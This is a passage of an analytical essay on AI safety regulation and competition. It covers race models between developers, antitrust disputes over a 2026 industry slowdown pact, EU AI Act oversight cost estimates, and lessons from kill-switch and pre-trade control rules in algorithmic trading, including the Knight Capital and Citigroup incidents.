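If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps between these thresholds, because developers would all prefer safety but drift away from it. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, regulation does harm because it slows down developers who would have benefited from moving fast even after the setbacks. The invented example has the same three ranges, with boundaries at 0.4 and 4. In long races, where income along the way matters more than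 the final prize, safe developers often win without regulation, and Han and colleagues find conditions in which policy should encourage risk-taking.

The warning deserves some weight, but this model defines welfare as the average benefit to the developers, so a 30% chance of a setback can be acceptable because the winners arrive sooner. People who might be hurt by the setback and have no share in the prize would probably accept only a much lower risk. The boundaries, however, stay the same when the developers share one another's setbacks.

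In the model, a penalty can also be too weak to deter unsafe development. Han and colleagues let a regulator catch unsafe developers, who then lose their income for that round. In one set of runs, unsafe developers dominated even though the chance of being caught was 50% in every round and the chance of a setback was 60%. The income at stake in a round was 4, while the final prize was 10,000.

Askell and colleagues describe, without a formal model, conditions under which firms can cooperate voluntarily. Two of them correspond to numbers in the example. One is low exposure, meaning a firm loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not; here it loses 4.5. The other is low advantage, meaning a firm gains little by cheating; here it gains 3. A credible fine removes the advantage, and if the rival then complies, the exposure no longer matters. Askell and colleagues also warn that badly designed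 regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public. Regulators who cannot measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient. In the example, a regulator might not know whether a firm's accident losses were 0.3 or 3.

### When firms can watch and respond to each other

Real firms can speed up or slow down in response to their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and each firm decides how fast to develop its system. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

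If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can settle into "pacing", in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose profits would grow by 5% a year if both firms raced, and by 3% if both slowed to the pace of safety research. Slowing down is then more profitable for the pair once the effective risk of disaster exceeds 2% a year, but each firm may still be tempted to race at that level. At intermediate levels of risk, though, a mandate might need only a modest fine, because a firm would rather slow down if it expects its rival to do so.

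Tan's (2025) model is bleaker. As *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) summarizes it, the expected loss from a misaligned system falls equally on the leading and following firms, so it does not affect a firm's choice between leading and following. Firms can keep racing even when the race has a negative expected value, a range Tan calls the "Suicide Region". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses reduces the risk of disaster for both itself and its rival, so greater danger deters it from racing on. The need for a mandate in a very dangerous race therefore depends on whether one firm's restraint prevents a disaster or merely changes who causes it.

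The models also differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' race between two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns both teams' capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The teams in the older model choose only once, so they cannot respond to what they learn later. AI companies release new systems every few months, so the newer model, in which firms can respond to each other, seems closer to their situation. This supports laws that make companies disclose what they have built.

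*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) separates the company that provides a model from the firms that build products on it, much as the AI Act does. It assumes perfect enforcement, so its results concern how strict the standard is, not the chance of being caught breaking it. A minimum safety standard for finished products has no effect unless it exceeds the level that competition already produces. A minimum standard for the provider can raise the provider's investment, but the downstream firms then spend less on safety, which may cancel part of the gain. A strict duty on model providers could have the same side effect if their customers treat it as a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

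*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into a contest for the prize, the risk a firm imposes on others, and impatience, which is a preference for early profits over later ones. In the example of A and B, the 3 represents the contest and the 1.5 represents the imposed risk. Impatience plays no part because everything happens at once. A real firm might be impatient even without rivals, so a level playing field would not by itself make it careful.

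Players can also respond differently to the same incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which the unsafe choice is faster and pays more in every round, but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Language models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's strategies were more varied. A payoff table is therefore more useful for identifying the pressure on a firm than for predicting what any particular firm will do.

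### Why firms might want a law rather than an agreement

A and B could promise each other to keep oversight. Each would then earn 10 instead of 8.5, but either could still gain another 3 by breaking the promise. The agreement would need a penalty to hold, and competitors who agree to penalise each other for developing products too freely may be breaking antitrust law.

Events in September 2026 showed how quickly that risk can arise. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the risks more acute. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit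 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a "narrow waiver" from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead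 anyway.

Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. That rules out the agreement between A and B and leaves each firm two lawful choices: it can keep oversight alone and earn 5.5, or ask for a law that binds its rival too.

The suit is only an allegation, and it concerns the pace of development rather than human oversight. An agreement that every company will keep a working shutdown switch would restrict competition much less, because companies could still compete on speed, price and quality. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

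The experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One thought a standard-setting organisation might work within current law. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third doubted that regulators are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence of engineers' ban on competitive bidding. One respondent preferred to regulate AI in advance rather than address agreements between companies.

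An exemption also looks politically unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

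On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Without fines, the accord leaves most of the gain from cheating in place, although a company caught breaking a public promise may lose customers. The White House was considering binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the accord becomes law, the audits could still prove useful because they raise the chance of catching cheating.

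By November, Amodei had turned to legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an AI law alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. The proposals include testing, audits and outside evaluators with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An evaluator inside the company is more likely to notice missing oversight than an inspector who reads its paperwork, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter violations. A law can also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. But a company may want such a law partly for its own advantage, since the same duty can cost a small rival more per sale.

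## What does compliance cost, and do rivals bear it equally?

A mandate can bind every firm in a market and still cost some much more than others. A stop control is mostly a one-off cost, while human review adds to the cost of every decision. Firms also pay for audits, training and upkeep, which cost roughly the same every year, however much a firm sells. The mix of these three kinds of cost determines whether larger firms have an advantage.

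### One rule, two lenders

Suppose two firms use AI to screen loan applications, and the law requires a stop control and a human check of every decision. The small firm handles 10,000 applications a year and the large one 10 million. Each spends €200,000 on engineering that lasts four years (€50,000 a year), plus €70,000 a year on audits and upkeep. Each also pays reviewers €32 an hour, or about €0.53 per decision at one minute each. The example is invented, but the amounts are close to researchers' estimates for the EU.

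| | 10,000 decisions a year | 10 million decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and fixed yearly costs | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Human review | €5,333 | €5.33 million |
| Total per year | €125,333 | €5.45 million |
| Cost per decision | €12.53 | €0.55 |

The small lender pays about 23 times as much per decision as the large one for the stop control and the review together. If the law required only the stop control, the small lender would pay €12 per decision and the large one 1.2 cents, a thousandfold difference. If it required only the review, both would pay 53 cents. Requiring review therefore comes closer to a level playing field than requiring a stop control, even though it costs the large lender far more in total. The gap widens again if reviewers check only one decision in a hundred, with the small lender paying about 700 times as much per decision as the large one.

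Real firms differ in other ways. A small lender that rents its system may get a stop control from the supplier at little extra cost. A large lender probably has more products to adapt. A traditional lender whose staff already read every application pays nothing extra for review, so the mandate reduces its automated rivals' cost advantage.

### Where the EU's estimate of €7,764 comes from

The EU's estimate of what human oversight costs dates from 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) puts the figure at €7,764 a year for an average system. That covers a tenth of a data scientist's post (€6,400), extra software (€500) and 27 hours of other staff time (€864).

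The cost estimates use the Standard Cost Model, a common way of estimating regulatory burdens, which multiplies a standard time for each task a rule creates by an hourly wage. The wage was €32, the European average for information and communication work, though some of the firms consulted thought it too low. The reference system cost €170,000 to develop. Human oversight was estimated to cost 4.6% of that, about a quarter of the €29,277 estimated for all five requirements then planned.

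Renda and colleagues admitted that human oversight fitted their method badly. They did not know how many existing systems had too little oversight, what kind regulators would accept, or whether firms would have to redesign their products. The tenth of a post is an assumption that does not change with the number of decisions. At €32 an hour, €6,400 buys 200 hours, enough for 12,000 one-minute reviews. That would be enough for the small lender but would cover only 0.12% of the large lender's decisions. Reviewing all of the large lender's decisions would cost nearly 700 times the official estimate.

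The figure also leaves out losses from delay. Some respondents to the EU's consultation pointed out that human oversight does most harm where a system has to react very fast, as in high-frequency trading or avoiding a car accident. A firm in such a market could lose more from the delay than it pays the reviewer.

The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put compliance at a modest €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. That total excludes human oversight, because the Commission counted only suppliers' costs and treated oversight as a running cost of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the organisations that use AI. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, warn readers to treat the impact assessment and the supporting study as separate sources, because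 the Commission left out some cost categories that the study included.

### How critics arrived at €31 billion

Mueller soon publicized a much larger estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which announced the findings of a report he had written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal. He also said that a small or mid-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

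CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the supporting study, objected to this use of its numbers. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), it explained that the €31 billion came from applying its 17% compliance cost to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. The 17% also assumed a firm that previously did nothing the law required. Human oversight makes up about a quarter of that cost, so Mueller's method implies about €8 billion for oversight over five years. Correcting only for the share of high-risk systems reduces this to about €0.8 billion. Both figures depend on the assumption of a tenth of a post.

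CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure is weaker. It suggested that the Center had simply added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. But Renda and colleagues had published the same sum. They gave €401,450 as the top of the first-year range for a firm with 100 employees, one product and no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it makes its products). So the figure is genuine, but it is for an expensive case and for companies that supply high-risk systems, whereas Mueller wrote about firms that deploy them.

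Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated Mueller's further claim that the cost would take 40% of a small firm's profits. The calculation assumes a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, or €1 million in profit. In later years, the €71,400 for maintenance would take about 7% of that profit.

Commission staff told WIRED, for its article *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that counting the quality system would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI already have one. That may be true of a medical device manufacturer, but it is less convincing for a start-up, and Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have one. None of the €400,000 pays for people to oversee an AI system. The €62,400 it includes for "oversight" is the salary of someone who maintains the quality system.

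In the same estimates, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs would be the same for every firm and that the other half would grow with the number of staff. On that assumption, a firm with 50 employees and no quality system would pay between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year, about 60% more per employee than a firm with 100. The even split is a guess, but it is plausible that smaller firms would pay more per employee. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed in 2025 to let small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality system, an option then open only to the very smallest firms. That would reduce paperwork but would not cover the cost of a reviewer.

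Later estimates improve little on the €7,764 figure. Intellera (2022) studied the burden on small firms but built on the same supporting study. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined general-purpose models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ computing operations but concentrated on evaluations, documentation and quality management.

### What companies said in 2025

Because there are so few measurements, researchers have asked companies directly. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose people from civil society groups and from small and large companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and carmaking. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers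 access to its networks, so companies with strong views on the Act may be overrepresented.

Most interviewees welcomed a common European framework. The software company SAP said complying with one act was easier than complying with 27, and several others thought a single set of rules would make competition fairer across member states. These views give some support to the level-playing-field argument, though they concern differences between countries more than differences between careful and careless firms.

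The companies complained most about documentation, especially where the AI Act repeats rules they already follow. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. For Tiplu, which makes hospital software, human oversight was the only "really new" requirement. If Tiplu is right, regulated firms will save less on oversight than on paperwork. Renda and colleagues had estimated how prepared each industry was from how heavily it used data, but a bank can use a lot of data without having anyone check its AI.

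Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology firm, said that companies that take the Act seriously are at a disadvantage because they spend heavily on compliance while others ignore the law until someone enforces it. If she is right, passing a mandate can temporarily worsen the competitive penalty, since conscientious firms start paying for compliance before the authorities can make their rivals do the same.

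These are opinions, and most are predictions, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. Some are also inaccurate. Zerhusen said the Act was about a thousand pages long, but the official English text has 144. The interviews help identify which duties firms worry about, but they cannot show how much those duties cost.

### Why a large firm might want the mandate

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose the large lender earns €1 on each decision and the law requires only a stop control, which costs it €120,000 a year. If small competitors stop competing and the large lender gains 200,000 of their applications, it earns an extra €200,000, which is €80,000 more than the control costs. It needs to grow by only 2%, and its profit does not depend on whether the rule makes anyone safer.

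The result changes if the law requires a person to check every decision. The large lender then pays €5.45 million a year, and 200,000 extra applications fall far short of covering that unless it can also raise its prices. A selfish established company should therefore prefer switches, audits and documentation to human review. If it campaigns for a costly supervision duty that it could avoid, it is harder to suspect it of selfish motives.

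Companies in the Bertelsmann study expected the AI Act to favour large firms, which have legal departments and can spread the cost. Some also thought that customers were turning to big suppliers because they assumed those suppliers complied. Renda and colleagues expected set-up costs to deter newcomers more than companies that had already paid them. This evidence supports the claim that large firms would bear the burden more easily, but it does not show that they support mandates for that reason.

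Legislators can answer the objection by exempting small firms. The AI Kill Switch Act would bind only companies with at least $500 million in revenue from very expensive models, so a start-up would pay nothing and might gain an advantage. But the burden would still differ among the companies it covers. If a switch and its procedures cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

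The EU chose not to exempt small suppliers of high-risk systems. The European Commission expected them to bear costs similar to those of large companies, and argued that even a small software firm can affect millions of people. That is a good safety argument. But without an exemption, the AI Act gives large firms more of a cost advantage than the American bill would, at least over very small rivals.

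### Could control be a selling point?

Mark Beall, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, claims that controllable agents reach the market sooner and win customers. If he is right, much of what is counted here as a cost would be a benefit. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and he expects control to open markets where mistakes have serious consequences. The economist Michael Porter made a related claim about regulation and innovation in general.

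Estimates based only on compliance costs could easily miss such a benefit. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* calls these costs an important first step but says analysts should also consider consumers' trust, the costs passed on in prices and the effects on small firms. A hospital might reasonably refuse to buy an agent that it cannot stop. If enough buyers do the same, a supplier could recover the cost of an off switch through extra sales.

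Beall's statement contains no data, however. To support the claim about speed, he would need release times for comparable systems with and without strong controls. To support the claim about customers, he would need evidence that buyers choose or pay more for systems they can stop. Showing that successful companies have good controls would not be enough, because a rich company can afford both better controls and a better product.

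The Bertelsmann interviews offer Beall only limited support. Companies reported that customers had begun to ask about compliance, but often in terms too vague to act on. In one tender, the customer wanted assurance that a product met all legal requirements that might apply, now or in the future. A supplier with a well-tested stop control gains little from such a question, because a competitor with a worse one can give the same answer. Several companies also said that legal checks and documentation were lengthening development. That does not refute Beall, who was talking about technical controls, but a mandate usually brings legal checks and documentation as well.

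## What happened when trading firms had to install kill switches and pre-trade controls?

American brokers have had to put automatic limits on computerised share trading since 2011, and European law has required trading firms to have a kill switch since 2018. These markets therefore provide a record of what firms did once the controls became compulsory, which does not yet exist for AI.

In algorithmic trading, software decides what to buy or sell, when, and at what price, then sends the order to an exchange. This can take less than a thousandth of a second, so people can't approve each order. Instead, they set limits beforehand and intervene when something goes wrong. A pre-trade control is an automatic limit on price, size or credit that rejects an order before it reaches the market. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders, and many versions also block new ones. Requiring either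 is similar to imposing a shutdown duty, although a pre-trade control works without human intervention.

### One faulty order, check by check

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule on pre-trade controls, gives the example of a trader who wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2 each but enters 2 shares at $2,000. The size check lets the order through because two shares is a tiny purchase, and the credit check does too because the order is worth $4,000 either way. The price check rejects the order because $2,000 is far above the current quote of about $2. Without that check, the exchange would fill the order at the best price on offer, which for a rarely traded share could be far above $2.

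A malfunctioning algorithm is harder to catch because each of its orders may look normal. The SEC describes one that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth $6,000 and passes the price and size checks, but the total grows by $6 million a second, reaching $720 million if nobody notices for two minutes. A $10 million credit limit would block the algorithm in under two seconds, provided the system counts orders as they go out. A system that counts only completed trades may react too late, so the SEC told brokers to count orders sent, though they may apply a discount for orders that are unlikely to result in trades.

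The kill switch is for orders that get past these limits. It can cancel orders that have not yet been executed, but it cannot undo trades, so its value depends on how quickly someone decides to use it.

### Why brokers sold access without checks

Only members can trade directly on an American stock exchange, and members must be registered brokers. Other traders, such as hedge funds, send their orders under a broker's identification code. Before the rule, some of these orders went straight to the exchange instead of passing through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access when no one checked the orders on the way.

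Customers wanted naked access because each check added a delay. A fast trader may profit by buying at an old price just before the seller updates it, while a trader who arrives second earns nothing. An academic draft quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013) describes speed as one of the ways trading firms compete. One estimate that the SEC cited put naked access at 38% of daily American share volume, while a broker that commented on the proposal gave a range of 10% to 38%.

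A broker that insisted on checks risked losing its fastest customers to one that did not, which is the kind of competitive disadvantage a mandate is supposed to remove. The SEC knew of brokers that had refused to offer naked access because of the danger, and it feared that competition would eventually force them to offer it. A flood of mistaken orders could also move prices for everyone in the market. In September 2008, erroneous orders from a single market participant briefly sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%.

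Exchanges had different rules, so a trader who disliked one exchange's requirements could use another. Nasdaq won approval for a stricter rule in January 2010, then delayed it for almost a year. The SEC cited the potential for regulatory arbitrage as a reason to set a single standard for all exchanges. In the SEC's announcement, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared naked access to lending a car to an unlicensed friend and letting him drive alone.

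### What the American rule requires

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, places the duty on the broker. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders above a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. It must restrict its trading systems to authorised people and give its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

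The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. It may buy the software from an outside company, but not from the customer whose orders the software will check. Some brokers had accepted customers' assurances that they had suitable controls, and the SEC objected that such customers were in effect policing themselves.

Under the proposal, some orders could have been sent without passing through any broker's checks. Besides exchanges, shares trade on private platforms called alternative trading systems, and some of these accept customers who are not brokers. After commenters pointed this out, the final rule made the platform's operator responsible for checking those customers' orders. This added about 80 firms to the 1,295 that the SEC had expected to cover.

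The rule applies to brokers' own trading too. Some firms wanted it limited to naked access, where the danger was greatest, but others argued that brokers should not be able to favour their own trades over their customers'. The SEC agreed to cover both brokers' and customers' trades, and wrote that the rule might promote competition by "establishing a level playing field for broker-dealers".

Customers were less sure that the playing field was level. On the day the last part of the rule took effect, *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) reported one complaint. Adam Afshar, who ran an investment firm that traded by computer, warned of a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded faster than their customers. A broker's own order has to pass only the broker's checks, whereas a customer's order has to reach the broker first. A customer could shorten that route by registering as a broker,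 but it would then have to run the checks itself. One commenter expected some algorithmic firms to register.

The SEC expected the controls to cost most brokers little. It estimated an average of about $83,000 per broker to set them up and $82,000 a year to run them, or roughly $113 million a year across 1,375 firms. Commenters gave much higher figures, in one case more than $2 million a year for the systems alone. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers already had much of what they needed. It estimated that a broker starting from nothing would spend about $270,000 on technology.

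It also conceded that the rule might drive some small brokers to merge and raise trading costs for customers, but refused to exempt small brokers. An exemption would have created a serious loophole, because a large trader could have sent dangerous orders through a small broker.

### Germany and the European Union

European law expressly requires a kill switch, unlike Rule 15c3-5. Germany acted first, with a 2013 law on high-frequency trading, which is algorithmic trading that relies on extreme speed and large numbers of orders. Firms that traded this way for their own profit on German markets needed a licence, even if they reached the market through a member's connection. The law also required controls on trading algorithms and labels on the orders they generated. The licence requirement depended on where a firm traded, so a firm could not escape it just by moving its office to another country.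 However, firms already licensed elsewhere in the EU could generally rely on that licence.

The EU followed with Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018 under MiFID II, the Union's main law on financial markets. Its requirements for firms that use trading algorithms include:

- Kill functionality. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue to which it is connected.
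- Pre-trade controls. These include limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages a firm sends. A firm must also have a way to stop a strategy after it has executed a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.
- Real-time monitoring. Staff must watch for signs of disorderly trading while the algorithms are running, and the system must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

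The monitoring requirement is a supervision duty, so the European rules combine both kinds. They do not require a person to approve each order, a requirement that would end high-speed trading. One trader and one risk officer can watch thousands of orders a second if the system flags the right ones.

MiFID II also bans customers from trading through a member's connection without controls, and the member, not the customer, must set the limits. A separate regulation requires trading venues to have kill functionality. An order may therefore be checked against similar limits by the trading firm, the member whose connection it uses and the exchange. These checks partly duplicate each other, but they provide some protection when a firm's own controls are poor.

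### The American futures rule that regulators abandoned

Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, come under a different US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 2015 it proposed its own controls, called Regulation AT. The proposal would have made many algorithmic trading firms install pre-trade controls themselves, and some would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. It would also have given officials access to the firms' source code without a subpoena. Trading firms guard that code closely and fought the idea hard. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020.

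The CFTC then adopted three short principles. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading, subject all electronic orders to its own pre-trade controls, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. Exchanges largely decide the details. The principles are less demanding than the withdrawn Regulation AT, but earlier CFTC rules already required the firms that guarantee customers' trades to screen orders against risk limits.

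The episode shows that firms can also avoid a costly duty by blocking it before it becomes law. The trading firms did not need to move to another country, and the controls that survived were those the exchanges could run for them.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a little over a year after the market access rule began to apply, its software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

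The fault was in a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had installed new code on the program's servers over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped this function once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had once activated the old function. When orders with that signal reached the eighth server, the old function began sending small orders to the market and no longer stopped when the customers' orders were filled.

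The faulty server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had controls, but most checked orders before they entered the faulty program. None compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. A price limit did not apply to these orders because customers had sent them before the market opened. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders.

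Senior staff also saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so they had to remember them. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

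Knight had no procedure for halting the program, and its engineers tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function as well. Disconnecting the program would have been crude but much cheaper. If losses had built up evenly, doing so after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money.

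The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy. It merged with another trading firm the following year. The SEC (2013) said the $12 million penalty was the first under the market access rule. The accident had already cost about 38 times that amount. A larger fine seems unlikely to have made Knight much more careful, since the risk of losing the company had not done so.

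Knight had thought it was complying. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. According to the SEC, the review did not consider what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. Langer and colleagues describe the same weakness in checklists for AI oversight. For more than a year, brokers that had installed proper limits competed with one that had not, under a rule that was supposed to treat them alike.

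### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units and created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*.

Citigroup's traders could dismiss a "soft" pre-trade block but could not override a "hard" one. The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks, according to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*. They all appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling down to read the rest. The trader had technically received a warning and made a decision, but this was token oversight. A single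 message saying that the order was more than 7,000 times its intended size would have been more useful than 711 separate alerts, although the system would have needed the intended size as an input.

The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. No control rejected the whole basket for its size. But the ability to cancel helped. The algorithm sold less than 1% of what it received, whereas Knight's program kept trading for 45 minutes.

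Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. *Enforcement Watch*, from the law firm Foot Anstey, notes that the regulator did not allege that the order caused the fall, though press reports did. Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) cites a Bloomberg figure of €300 billion temporarily wiped off European shares.

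Two British regulators fined Citigroup in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority imposed £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling, as Markets Media's *Citi Fined £61.6m for ‘Fat Finger’ Trade* (2024) reports. The PRA's case covered failings from April 2018 to May 2022. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

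Britain had left the EU by then but had kept very similar rules, so a bank could not have avoided controls on algorithmic trading by moving its trading desk between Paris and London.

In both cases, the fine came only after a very public accident. A firm with poor controls and better luck might have gone years without a penalty, saving the money that good controls cost. The playing field is therefore less level in practice than on paper. The two cases are also limited as evidence about safety, because they can't show how many accidents the rules prevented at other firms, where an order that a control rejects rarely makes the news.

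### What the checks did to trading

The best evidence on the wider market concerns the American rule. Most of the rule applied from July 2011, but brokers had until 30 November to start checking customers' orders against credit and capital limits. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used this gap to isolate the effect of those checks, comparing trading in 120 American stocks over four months around the November date.

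Trading became slower and less frequent. The *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* shows about 24% fewer quotes and 15% fewer trades after adjusting for changes in share prices and volatility. Some strategies that depended on extreme speed disappeared from the market.

Buying and selling shares became slightly cheaper after the rule, although firms that had opposed it predicted that less trading would make it more expensive. The effective spread, a measure of what an investor pays to trade immediately, fell by about 0.004 percentage points from an average of 0.067% of the share price, or roughly 6%. That saves about 40 cents on a $10,000 trade, which adds up because investors trade billions of dollars' worth of shares every day.

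The new checks lowered investors' trading costs by slowing the fastest traders, who made money by trading at out-of-date prices. A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell a share, and it earns the small difference between the two prices. When news arrives, it loses money if someone trades at its old prices before it can update them, so it charges everyone a little more to cover those losses. The checks gave market makers more time to update, so they lost less. Because they were competing with one another, they passed the whole saving on to investors.

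Several tests support this reading. The same calculation for November 2012, when no rule changed, showed no significant fall in market makers' losses to faster traders, so the time of year is probably not the cause. Those losses also did not fall when the first part of the rule took effect in July 2011. An early draft reported a 9.6% fall in the effective spread, according to Themis Trading, and the published version still reports a fall, though a smaller one.

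This result is what the level-playing-field argument predicts, and it fits the invented example of firms A and B because much of the value of naked access came from being faster than someone else. Once every broker had to make the checks, customers lost that advantage over one another, and the market as a whole was slightly better off.

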